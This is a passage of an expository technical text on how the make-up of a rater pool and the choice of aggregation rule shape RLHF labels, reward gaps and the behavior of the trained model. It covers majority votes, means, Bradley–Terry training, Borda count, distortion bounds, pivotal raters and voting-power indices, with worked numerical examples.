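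Suppose that 90% of raters from the Malay Peninsula accept 1957 and 60% accept 1963, while 65% of raters from Sabah and Sarawak accept 1957 and 95% accept 1963. Each answer has majority approval in every mixture of the two groups, so neither has a threshold share. But if the developer records only the answer with the most approvals, the recorded answer changes from 1963 to 1957 when the peninsula's share of raters passes one half.

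In Chua and colleagues' data from Malaysia, a single-winner rule gave a very different picture of support from a count of all the answers that at least two of the three raters accepted:

| Position of the answer | Prompts it won | Prompts with majority approval | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 | 79 | 212 |
| Second | 36 | 80 | 220 |
| Third | 14 | 73 | 193 |

Tie-breaking may explain much of the contrast. On 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more answers tied for the most approvals, and Chua and colleagues describe the tie-break only as arbitrary or implementation-dependent. If it favored whichever answer came first, as some software does by default, the third answer could never win a tie. That would also explain how the first answer won 21 more prompts than the second despite receiving fewer approvals overall.

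Chance could also account for most of the overlap between accepted answers, even on a stricter count than the one that gave the 79% figure. All three raters accepted at least two of the answers on 21.5% of prompts, and would have done so on about 18% if they had accepted answers at random.

The raters' written reasons are more informative. One prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three raters accepted an answer that took a practical, corporate view. Two also accepted a second answer, and one reason given was that it explained the tension between national language identity and communication in the private sector. A single-winner label would discard this second answer along with any that all three raters had rejected. This information is lost whatever the reason for the overlap.

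Chua and colleagues argue that recruiting a more diverse pool won't solve the problem if the developer still reduces the judgments to one winner. Their study also shows how hard it is to get a diverse panel for each item. They selected 44 of 53 volunteers to cover Malaysia's main ethnic groups and a range of ages, but only 20 remained after they removed incomplete or unusable work. They also assigned raters to prompts at random, so a question about Sabah could go to three people from elsewhere. They expect this made them underestimate the overlap, though outsiders might also accept several answers because they know less about the subject.

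A developer who labeled each answer separately as acceptable or not would keep both 1957 and 1963, whatever the mix of raters in the hypothetical pool. Separate labels don't always remove the effect of composition, because an answer can still have its own threshold share, as the one in the running example does. They also don't rank two acceptable answers, and a developer needs that ranking to train a model to prefer one of them.

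## Mean ratings and pooled reward training

When a developer averages ratings, the result changes in proportion to the pool's composition. If Group A makes up a share *p* of the raters, and the two groups' own averages are *m*(A) and *m*(B), the mean rating of the whole pool is

*p* · *m*(A) + (1 − *p*) · *m*(B)

In the running example, Group A's ratings average 4.2 and the other group's average 2.4, so the pool's mean is 2.4 + 1.8*p*, where *p* is Group A's share. Each extra percentage point of Group A adds 0.018 to the mean, whatever the starting share. The mean reaches the pass mark of 3 when *p* is one-third, but the answer needs a Group A share of 40% to win a majority vote. In pools between those two shares, such as the one with 36% from Group A, the answer passes on its mean but loses the vote.

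A small recruiting error has little effect if the developer stores the mean, since missing the intended share by five percentage points changes it by only 0.09. But the threshold returns when the developer compares the mean with another value. If both groups gave another answer an average of 3.2, the answer in the running example would outrank it only in pools with more than 44% of raters from Group A.

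### Strong opinions and generous raters

A vote depends on how many raters approve, while a mean also depends on how far their ratings lie from the pass mark. Suppose everyone in Group A who gave the answer a 5 had given it a 4. Group A's approval rate would still be 80%, and the threshold share for the vote would still be 40%. But Group A's mean would fall to 3.6, and the threshold share for the mean would rise from 33% to 50%. If instead the Group B raters who gave the answer a 1 had given it a 2, the threshold share for the mean would fall to 25%.

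Such differences may reflect how strongly raters feel or only how they habitually use the scale. Some people give a 5 only to perfect answers, while others give it to any satisfactory one. If these habits differ between groups, recruiting more of one group changes the mean even when the groups agree about the answer. Raters can also use the scale tactically. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give the example of people who leave extreme online ratings to pull the average toward their own view. On a scale from 1 to 5, one member of a panel of five can move the mean by at most 0.8 by changing their rating.

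If every rater judges every answer, a rater who adds a point to every score doesn't change the ranking, because all the means rise equally. But a rater who spreads scores more widely has more influence on it. Suppose one rater gives answers X, Y and Z ratings of 5, 3 and 1, and another gives them 2, 3 and 4. The two raters rank the answers in opposite orders, but X has the highest mean, 3.5, because the first rater's scores are further apart.

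Per-rater standardization removes the effects of both habits. The developer subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores, then divides by the scores' standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. One rater's scores become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the other's become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so all three answers tie.

That result is fairer if the first rater merely likes round extremes, but wrong if that rater cares twice as much about the difference. Standardization treats the two cases alike. It also discards the overall level of a rater's scores. Someone who saw only bad answers and rated them 1 and 2 gets the same standardized scores as someone who saw good ones and rated them 4 and 5, so a pass mark of 3 can no longer be applied. A rater who gave every answer the same score has a standard deviation of zero and drops out. Developers who believe the spread of a rater's scores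 reflects real intensity can keep it by subtracting the rater's average without dividing by the standard deviation. Neither adjustment changes how many raters each group has, so neither corrects a skewed pool by itself.

### From the lowest rating to the highest

The mean is one member of a family of rules that Park and colleagues describe. For *N* raters with scores *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the combined score is

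(1/α) · log[(exp(α*r*₁) + … + exp(α*r*ₙ)) / *N*]

As α approaches zero, the result approaches the mean. Large negative values of α bring the result close to the lowest score, and large positive values bring it close to the highest. Park and colleagues apply the formula to reward functions fitted to each rater's comparisons. Applying it to the ratings in the running example instead shows how much the choice of α matters.

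| α | Threshold share of Group A for a combined score of 3 |
|---|---|
| Very large and negative (lowest rating) | None: the answer always fails |
| −1 | 87% |
| 0 (mean) | 33% |
| 1 | None: the answer always passes |
| Very large and positive (highest rating) | None: the answer always passes |

At the two extremes, the result depends on whether a group has any raters in the pool, not on how many it has. Park and colleagues give an example in which one rater favors an answer by 60% to 40% and all the others oppose it by 80% to 20%. Under a rule based on the lowest reported probabilities, the lone rater can raise the answer's combined probability from one-third to 60% by overstating their preference, no matter how many raters oppose it.

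They defend the family with six axioms from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. One of them, the Pigou–Dalton principle, favors moving benefit from better-off to worse-off people, but in its usual form it rules out positive values of α. With α at 1, scores of 0 and 2 combine to 1.43, while two scores of 1 combine to 1. A developer who accepts the principle can therefore use only the mean or rules that give more weight to dissatisfied raters.

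### The reward gap

Most reward models learn from comparisons, which contain no ratings to average. The running example also applies to pooled comparisons if its approval rates are treated as rates of preferring answer X to answer Y. Group A then prefers X in 80% of its comparisons and Group B in 30%. X wins 48% of all comparisons when Group A makes up 36% of the pool, and 55% when the pool is evenly mixed.

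Let *s* be the share of comparisons that X wins and *d* the fitted gap r(X) − r(Y). Training chooses *d* to maximize the average log-probability of the recorded choices:

*s* · log P(X beats Y) + (1 − *s*) · log P(Y beats X)

At the maximum, the Bradley–Terry probability that X beats Y equals *s*. The reward gap is therefore the log-odds of the pooled share:

*d* = log[*s* / (1 − *s*)]

The mean rating is −0.08 in the pool with 36% from Group A and +0.20 in the evenly mixed pool. Its sign changes when Group A makes up 40% of the pool, the same threshold as for the majority vote.

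If the developer trains on majority labels instead of individual judgments, the pool's composition has a larger effect on the gap. Three-person panels favor X 47% of the time in one pool and 57% in the other. Training on those labels across many similar pairs would produce gaps of about −0.12 and +0.30, and larger panels would widen both gaps.

### How optimization enlarges the gap

A gap of 0.20 looks small, but the developer then adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far the adjustment goes. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the standard solution. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

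starting probability × exp(reward / penalty weight)

If X and Y start out equally likely, the odds of X after optimization are exp(*d* / penalty weight). With a penalty weight of 1, the model would choose X exactly as often as the raters did, 48% or 55% of the time depending on the pool. With a weight of 0.1, it raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. The odds of X become about 0.45 after training on one pool and 7.4 after training on the other, which are probabilities of 31% and 88%, so a seven-point difference between the pools becomes a 57-point difference in the model's behavior.

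These figures describe two answers in isolation and a model that reaches the optimum. Training usually stops earlier in practice, and one reward model has to score answers to many prompts. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on these details, since a smaller penalty always moves the model further toward the answer with the higher reward. DPO has the same optimum in theory.

### Label volume as weight

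The share *s* is measured in comparisons, and raters don't all label the same number. If the two groups have equal headcounts but Group B's raters each label twice as many comparisons as Group A's, Group A supplies a third of the labels. Support for X then falls from 55% to 47%, which changes the preferred answer.

| Pool | Comparisons won by X | Reward gap | Odds of X with a penalty weight of 0.1 | Probability of X |
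|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% from A, equal volume | 48% | −0.08 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 50% from A, equal volume | 55% | +0.20 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 50% from A, B labels twice as many | 47% | −0.13 | 0.26 | 21% |

Group B doesn't need to supply twice as many labels, because the sign changes at one and a half times. A table of rater demographics that counts people would show a balanced pool in both cases. The developer has to count labels instead, preferably by topic, since a group that labels most of the medical questions can largely determine which medical answers are preferred even if it supplies a minority of all labels.

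*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) attributes unequal accuracy across rater groups in a simulation to label frequency. The pooled reward model predicted one group's choices 56% of the time and the other two groups' choices about 41% and 40% of the time. But each group had 20 simulated raters with similar workloads, so label frequency can hardly explain the difference.

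### Unanimous and divided raters

In the evenly mixed pool, the 55% support for X comes from two groups that disagree sharply. A pool in which everyone chose X 55% of the time would produce the same reward gap of 0.20. Majority labels discard even more information, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote become the same label.

Training on every judgment should in principle separate 3–2 pairs from 5–0 pairs, since a 60% share corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41, while unanimity pushes the gap up without limit. But a reward model has to score pairs it has never seen, using only their text. To separate them, it would need to learn which kinds of answers divide raters, and Bradley–Terry training has no objective for this separate from predicting which answer wins.

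Zhang and colleagues tested whether small reward gaps could identify the pairs on which raters strongly diverged. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a divided pair has a smaller gap than a pair with high agreement. Random guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, their Bradley–Terry models scored 0.46 when trained on majority labels and 0.44 when trained on all judgments. The corresponding scores on HelpSteer2 were 0.48 and 0.49. Two larger reward models also scored below 0.5 on MultiPref, at 0.49 and 0.40.

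The text does contain some clues about which pairs divide raters. Training a model to predict both the average score and the variance across raters raised AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences, but detection was still far from reliable. AI judges had similar difficulty on MultiPref, where one picked a winner on 74% of divided pairs and 73% of pairs with high agreement. It did somewhat better on HelpSteer2, picking a winner on 57% of divided pairs and 65% of the others.

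This is a practical problem for a developer concerned about the composition of the rater pool. A different pool could most easily reverse the labels on pairs that divide raters, yet training may optimize for those labels as strongly as for labels on which raters agree.

### Answering like a randomly drawn labeler

Pooled training can favor the majority less strongly than the example with a penalty weight of 0.1 suggests. In Proposition 4, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF can have the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery among labelers. For each query (a prompt with two candidate answers), the lottery picks one of the people who labeled it in training and uses the answer that person would give. Someone who supplied twice as many labels for a query is twice as likely to be picked.

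The result rests on four assumptions:

- A person's benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of its features, and the model scores answers with the same features.
- Each query is as common in training as in later use.
- Training reaches a point where small changes no longer improve the fit to the pooled labels, with no extra penalty on the model's parameters.
- The finished model chooses between the two answers at random, with the Bradley–Terry probability for their score gap.

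The proof uses the fact that, when training stops, the model's predicted choices deliver the same average amount of each feature as the labelers' recorded choices. Since people benefit only through the features, the model and the lottery benefit each person equally on average. The model may still answer a particular query differently if its features can't reproduce the labelers' split.

Under these assumptions, a group that supplies 36% of the labels on every query decides 36% of the answers, whereas it might decide none under a majority vote. This result depends on the assumption about random choice. Optimization with a small penalty weight makes the model choose the higher-scoring answer more often than the labelers did, and as the weight approaches zero the model always chooses it. In the two-answer example, stronger optimization therefore moves the outcome from a lottery among raters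 toward a majority vote.

The lottery also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. A rater from Group A who prefers X 80% of the time can gain by choosing it every time. If all of Group A did so, X's support in the evenly mixed pool would rise from 55% to 65%, and the threshold share would fall from 40% to 29%. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this incentive disappears when raters already make perfectly consistent choices, because they have nothing left to exaggerate.

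They estimated the preferences of 2,387 raters in Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments about language-model answers, and calculated how much each rater benefits and how each rater's participation affects the others. Some raters would be worse off under pooled RLHF than with a model that picked answers at random. Some would also be worse off than random with a model that maximized total benefit, so part of the loss comes from having one model serve people who want opposite things, and not from pooling.

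### Why pooled comparisons miss the average

The pooled reward can differ from the average of the raters' rewards. In the running example, training on Group A alone gives a reward gap of +1.39, and training on Group B alone gives −0.85. In an evenly mixed pool, the average of these gaps is +0.27, but pooled training gives +0.20. The average favors X once Group A exceeds 38% of the pool, while the pooled gap favors X only once Group A exceeds 40%.

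Shirali and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a variance term. If σ is the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a reward gap into a probability, then the share of comparisons that X wins is approximately

σ(average gap) + ½ · σ″(average gap) · variance of the gap across raters

Here σ″ is the second derivative of σ. It is negative when the average gap is positive, so disagreement pulls the share toward one half. In the evenly mixed pool, the average gap alone would give 56.7% support for X. The variance term lowers this to 54.6%, close to the true 55%. The approximation is less accurate when raters differ more.

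Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimators can't recover the variance from anonymous comparisons. Their correction requires pairs of judgments known to come from the same rater. Even the average they aim for isn't a neutral measure of benefit, because a Bradley–Terry reward depends on how consistently a rater chooses. A careless rater with strong opinions may appear to care less than a careful rater with mild ones.

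Mean ratings and pooled comparisons can give very different results when a minority has much at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students. If 80% of customers lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, the average gain is 1.2 points. But if everyone always chooses what benefits them more, the information loses 80% of comparisons. For the chatbot to keep mentioning the grant, low-income students would need to make up just over 9% of the pool with mean ratings, but more than half with pooled comparisons.

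Siththaranjan and colleagues don't conclude that the average is always better, because it gives great weight to people with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous. They prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover the average benefit if the data don't include what made the raters differ.

Raters given different instructions can disagree as much as raters with different incomes. The same researchers trained reward models on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the labels were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both. On helpfulness, the pooled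 model was 68% accurate, close to the helpfulness model's 73%, while the harmlessness model was 50% accurate. The pooled model was a compromise between the two goals, and the balance depended on the mix of labels.

### More than two answers

With three or more answers, pooled training ranks them by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to another answer from the set. They prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count when data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model is flexible enough to give each answer any score.

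The reason is much the same as with two answers. Training adjusts each answer's reward until its predicted wins match its actual wins across all its comparisons, so answers that win more often end up with higher rewards. A rater who chooses consistently contributes to each answer's win rate according to the answer's percentile in that rater's ranking, so the rater's favorite counts the same whether it is slightly or vastly better than the rest. When raters' deviations from the average have the same distribution for every answer, Borda count and average benefit rank the answers in the same order. The Pell Grant example does not meet that condition because the raters' opinions differ far more about one answer than about the others.

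Borda count also makes the result depend on which answers the developer compares. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups give three answers these rewards:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

When the third answer makes up 2% of those sampled for comparison, DPO ranks the second answer above the first. When it makes up 4%, DPO ranks the first above the second. The raters are the same in both cases, and collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't change either ranking. Researchers who vary a pool's composition therefore have to keep the mix of compared answers fixed, or they may mistake an effect of the answers for an effect of the raters.

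Another example from Shirali and colleagues concerns summaries. One group strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Borda count ranks medium first, although its average reward is 1 and the other two average 1.33. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". One could also call it a reasonable compromise, because a medium summary gives every group a reward of 1, while a long or short one gives two of the three groups a reward of 0. A rule that maximized the reward of the worst-off group would also choose medium.

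Public rankings can have the same property. On leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, users vote between two models' answers, and a single Bradley–Terry model is fitted to everyone's votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this in effect ranks the models by Borda count.

### How bad the loss can get

Gölz and colleagues use distortion to measure how much benefit can be lost by relying on comparisons. Distortion is the highest average benefit any model could provide, divided by the average benefit the trained model provides, for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what was possible.

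The bounds depend on how reliably raters choose the answer that benefits them more. Gölz and colleagues place each person's benefit from an answer between 0 and 1, and assume that the person prefers X to Y with probability σ(*c* · (benefit from X − benefit from Y)). Someone whose benefit is 1 from X and 0 from Y chooses Y 27% of the time when *c* is 1, and less than 1% of the time when *c* is 5.

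| Method | Distortion when the model can change freely | Distortion when it must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about *c*, and at most of order *c*² | Grows at least exponentially with *c* |
| Nash learning | About *c*/2 | About *c*/2 |
| Any method with one comparison per rater | At least about *c*/2 | At least about *c*/2 |

These approximations hold for large *c*. If the developer also correlates the draws of the two answers in a comparison, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for a given *c*. Nash learning drops the reward model and searches for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons.

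The exact lower limit for any method with one comparison per rater is (*c*/2) · (1 + e^−*c*) / (1 − e^−*c*). It is 1.08 when *c* is 1 and 2.53 when *c* is 5, so the worst case gets worse as raters become more consistent. When *c* is 5, raters choose a much better answer more reliably than a slightly better one, but they already choose the better answer 92% of the time when the difference is half the scale, so stronger preferences barely change the data.

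These are worst cases, and an ordinary dataset may be far from them. They also assume that raters come from the same population as users. Nash learning protects the average member of the pool, so it doesn't correct a pool with too few people from Group A. It may also react more abruptly to the pool's composition. With only two answers and no limit on how much the model can change, it always gives the majority's choice, so X would go from never appearing to always appearing as Group A's share passed 40%.

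A model that knows which groups a user belongs to can avoid some of this dependence by answering people differently. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that achieves the best possible worst-case bound on distortion for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's average distortion was 1.08 with this method, compared with 1.28 with Nash learning.

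Under this method, what a group's members get depends on the number of raters from the group, not on the group's share of the pool. The method's error for a group is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number. In a pool of 10,000, a group with a 1% share has about 100 raters, and its error limit is about ten times the limit for the whole pool.

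## Pivotal raters and groups

On a small item panel, one rater can reverse the label. A rater is pivotal if changing only that rater's judgment would change the label. A developer can also check whether the label would change if the rater were removed, which doesn't always give the same result. Which raters are pivotal also depends on the aggregation rule.

Suppose a panel of five rates the answer from the running example, and the ratings are 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2. The answer loses a majority vote 3–2. Any of the three raters who gave it a 2 could reverse the result by approving, so all three are pivotal, while the two who gave it a 5 are not. With an odd number of raters, a rater is pivotal exactly when the others split evenly, so a dissenter is never pivotal.

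The mean of the same ratings is 3.2, so the answer passes if the cutoff is 3. Now the two raters who gave it a 5 are pivotal, because either could make it fail by giving it a 3 instead. None of the other three could change the result alone, because lowering a 2 to a 1 would make the mean exactly 3, which still passes.

A different test is to remove a rater. Removing one who gave a 5 lowers the mean to 2.75, so the answer fails. Removing one who gave a 2 ties the vote at 2–2, so the label depends on the developer's rule for ties.

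On an odd panel, the middle rater sets the median. Any one rater can move it only within the range between the two middle ratings of the others. If five raters give 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, the one who gave 80 can move the median to any value from 75 to 85. When the median is compared with a pass mark, the pivotal raters are the same as in a majority vote on whether the answer reaches that mark.

When ratings are averaged, every rater moves the score a little, but a rater is pivotal only if the score is close enough to a cutoff for one rating to move it across. In a panel of 1,000, changing one rating on a scale from 1 to 5 moves the mean by at most 0.004. A single comparison also has little effect in pooled training. If the evenly mixed pool compares X and Y 10,000 times, reversing one comparison changes the reward gap of 0.20 by about 0.0004.

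### How often one vote matters

If the other raters on an odd panel of *n* each approve independently with probability *s*, a given rater is pivotal with probability

(2*k*)! / (*k*! · *k*!) · *s*^*k* · (1 − *s*)^*k*, where *k* = (*n* − 1)/2

The fraction with factorials counts the ways in which the others can split evenly, and the remaining terms give the probability of each.

| Raters on the panel | 50% support | 55% support | 80% support |
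|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 101 | 0.08 | 0.05 | Almost 0 |
| 1,001 | 0.025 | 0.0002 | Almost 0 |

At even support, a rater's chance of being pivotal in a large panel of *n* raters is close to √(2/(π(*n* − 1))) (Grimmett, 2018, *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*). Quadrupling the number of raters therefore roughly halves this chance. At any other level of support, it eventually falls much faster as the panel grows, because a large panel almost never splits evenly.

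When the developer draws panels at random, a rater from Group A is as likely to be pivotal as one from Group B, even if Group A is rare, because the formula depends only on the other raters. The chance that a panel contains at least one pivotal rater is higher than the chance that any one rater is pivotal. With nine raters and even support, 49% of panels split 5–4, and each of those has five pivotal raters. At 80% support, only 8% of panels split 5–4.

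Real datasets mix easy items with contested ones. If support were equally likely to take any value from 0% to 100%, a rater on a panel of *n* would be pivotal with probability exactly 1/*n*, according to Grimmett's calculation. A rater on panels of nine would then be pivotal on 11% of items, compared with 27% if every item had 50% support.

### Does a pivotal rater decide the label?

A 3–2 vote has three pivotal raters, and the recorded votes give no reason to say that any one of them decided the label. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses a measure, devised by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, that gives all three equal responsibility. A voter on the winning side has a degree of responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before that voter became pivotal. In a 6–5 vote, *k* is zero, so each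 of the six has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that this measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

The six responsibilities in the 6–5 vote add up to 6, so they aren't shares of a single decision. Each of the six votes was necessary, given the others, but none was sufficient. The objection is therefore right for a single item, because a pivotal rater decides the label only in the sense that every other member of the bare majority does too.

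The objection is weaker over a whole dataset. Suppose the same three raters judge every item, and one always approves while another always rejects. The label then always matches the third rater's judgment, so that rater is pivotal on every item. Each of the others is pivotal only when the third rater agrees with them.

A developer can create this situation deliberately by asking two raters first and calling in a third only if they disagree. The third rater is then always pivotal. If the first two come from the evenly mixed pool, which approves the answer in the running example at a rate of 55%, they disagree 49.5% of the time. The answer then passes 70% of the time if all the tie-breakers come from Group A, and 45% if they all come from Group B. The composition of the tie-breakers can therefore change the pass rate a good deal, even if they supply a small share of all judgments.

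### Influence on average

A rater can agree with the label most of the time without ever being pivotal. In *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004) distinguish a voter's influence, the chance of being pivotal, from the voter's effect. The effect is the probability that an option wins when the voter supports it minus the probability that it wins when the voter opposes it. If there are at least three voters and they all always vote the same way, nobody is ever pivotal, yet everyone has an effect of 1.

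The same gap appears in less extreme cases. Suppose support is one-third on half the items and two-thirds on the rest. In a panel of 101, a rater is pivotal on only about 0.02% of items. Yet the effect is near one-third, according to Grimmett's result for large panels, and the rater is on the winning side about two-thirds of the time.

Agreement with the final label is therefore poor evidence that a rater's judgment shaped it. Häggström and colleagues point out that someone whose vote never counts can have a large effect by always backing the expected winner. Similarly, a rater who guesses the majority's answer would look influential by this measure without contributing an opinion of their own.

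Pooled training calls for a measure of small changes, since one comparison seldom reverses anything. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate what would happen to total welfare if a developer gave one rater's judgment of one query slightly more weight. The effect is the product of two quantities:

- the difference between the rater's probability of choosing an answer and the trained model's probability of choosing it
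- the amount by which total welfare would change if training pushed the model toward that answer

A rater who agrees with the model on a query therefore has no marginal effect there. At the end of training, marginal effects average zero across all the training data, but individual effects can be positive or negative. If any are nonzero, the developer could raise total welfare by changing the weights.

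### Blocs and power indices

A group is pivotal if its members could change the label by changing their judgments together. Political scientists have long studied a similar question about parties and countries that vote as a bloc. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) describes the two best-known measures of voting power.

A bloc's Banzhaf index is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes by the other blocs in which its own vote determines the result. Lionel Penrose proposed this index in 1946, and John Banzhaf independently reinvented it in 1965. If blocs join a coalition one at a time, a bloc's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which its arrival first gives the coalition a majority.

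Suppose a panel has three blocs of 45, 45 and 10 raters, and the members of each bloc vote together. A majority needs 51 votes, so any two blocs can form one, but no single bloc can. A bloc decides the outcome when the other two disagree, which happens in two of their four possible vote combinations, so each bloc has a Banzhaf index of 1/2. If the blocs join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always completes the majority. Each bloc is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. By either measure, the bloc of 10 has as much power as a bloc of 45.

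Small changes in size can remove that power. If one bloc grows to 51, it wins every vote and the others have an index of zero. A bloc can also be powerless when no bloc has a majority. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives an example with blocs of 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. A majority needs 15 of the 29 votes, and the smallest bloc's two votes can never change the result. The other three blocs have equal power.

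The two indices are based on different assumptions about how people vote. Napel explains that the Banzhaf index is a bloc's chance of being pivotal if each bloc is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. The Shapley–Shubik index is that chance if all blocs share one probability of voting yes, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The Shapley–Shubik assumption also gives the figure of 1/*n* for individual raters.

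Election results contradict the coin-flip assumption. If people voted independently at random, the margin as a share of the vote would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, an exponent of −0.5. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, Gelman and colleagues found an exponent of only −0.16 across states. They attribute this to swings that move many voters in the same direction. When they removed the national swings from the data and reassigned congressional districts to states at random, the exponent became −0.494. A clearly better answer or a new instruction would similarly move many raters together, making close votes rarer than the Banzhaf index implies.

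### Groups that are divided

Demographic and ideological groups seldom vote unanimously. In the running example, 20% of Group A disapproves of the answer and 30% of Group B approves of it. A divided group of ten can't move ten votes from one side to the other, so an index that assumes its members all vote the same way can greatly overstate the group's power.

The measure of power in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) lets us calculate the difference. A voter's power is the change in the probability of an outcome when that voter switches sides. For a divided group, we can instead use the change in that probability when the group moves from a low approval rate to a high one. Suppose each divided group approves of half the answers at a rate of 60% and the other half at 40%, independently of the other groups, and a coin toss settles any 50–50 vote.

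| How the groups vote | Power of each group of 45 | Power of the group of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every group votes as a bloc | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Every group is divided | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Only the group of 10 votes as a bloc | 0.40 | 0.46 |

When every group is divided, power roughly follows size. But if the ten raters agree with each other while the two groups of 45 are divided, the ten have slightly more power than either larger group. The index misleads about small groups because it assumes every group is united, though some small groups are in fact united on some subjects. A developer needs to know how much the members of each group agree, as well as the group's share of the pool.

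Voting as a bloc also makes the other raters less likely to be pivotal. If nine raters choose independently and are equally likely to pick either option, each has a 27% chance of being pivotal. If three of them agree to all vote with the majority of the three, each of the three has a 39% chance, while each of the other six has only a 16% chance. The average falls to 23%. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (2013) cites Gelman's proof of the general result that, when everyone votes at random, average power is highest under a simple majority vote with no coalitions. Even without coordinating, three raters who apply the same unwritten rule, such as always preferring the longer answer, have the same effect as a bloc on any item where that rule settles their choice.

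### The effect of taking part

Voting power measures whether a rater or group could change an outcome, but not whether anyone would be better off. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore define a participation externality. For people *n* and *m*, it is

*m*'s welfare with a model trained on everyone's data − *m*'s welfare with a model trained without *n*'s data

When the developer removes *n*, the weights of the remaining people rise to compensate. The externality is positive if *m* benefits from *n*'s participation and negative if *m* is worse off because of it.

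Suppose two raters always prefer X and one always prefers Y, and each gains one point of welfare from getting the answer they prefer. Since pooled training can act like a lottery among labelers, the model chooses X two-thirds of the time. Without the rater who prefers Y, it would always choose X, so that rater's externality on each of the other two is −1/3. Under a majority vote, X wins with or without that rater, so the externality is zero. A rater who isn't pivotal in a vote can still affect everyone under pooled training.

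Wojtowicz and colleagues compare their measure to the pivot payment in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which bidders pay for the loss their presence causes to others. If three people value a painting at $10, $7 and $4, the first gets it and pays $7, because the second would otherwise have got it. The losing bidders don't change the outcome and pay nothing. Raters make no such payment, and adding one rater's data can sometimes help the others. The winner's presence can't help the other bidders in the auction, because they would get the best result for themselves without the winner. It can help in pooled training because that training doesn't maximize total welfare.

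Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these externalities for raters in the Community Alignment dataset. A labeling company had hired the raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 3,603 people took part and were told to follow their own opinions instead of an external standard. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 people with at least 20 responses, described the answers by 15 features, and estimated how much each person valued each feature. They could then calculate the effect of removing someone without retraining a language model each time.

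They compared several ways of combining the preferences. One maximizes total welfare but guarantees that nobody falls below a chosen floor, such as a loss of 5% of the most that person could gain. Under this rule, almost all the externalities came from a small number of people who would have fallen below the floor without protection. Keeping them above it pulled the model away from what suited everyone else, so removing one of them would have benefited the rest. The presence of a few people with unusual preferences can therefore matter, even if they are a tiny share of the pool.

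The estimates for individual pairs of people are imprecise. When Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's choices in the Community Alignment data into two random halves and calculated the externalities from each half, the two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.39. In a dataset about who should receive a kidney, with about 480 comparisons per person instead of 57, the correlation was 0.90. Estimates from the full Community Alignment data should be somewhat more reliable, but they are still a weak basis for judging any one rater. The researchers also averaged the externalities within demographic groups, which should reduce the noise.

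A developer who knew a rater's externality precisely would still have to decide whether that rater belongs in the pool. If the value were large and negative, the developer could limit the loss that accommodating the rater imposes on others, or accept that loss to protect someone the model would otherwise harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues work out the mathematics of both policies but leave open who should choose between them.

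## How far groups of raters disagree

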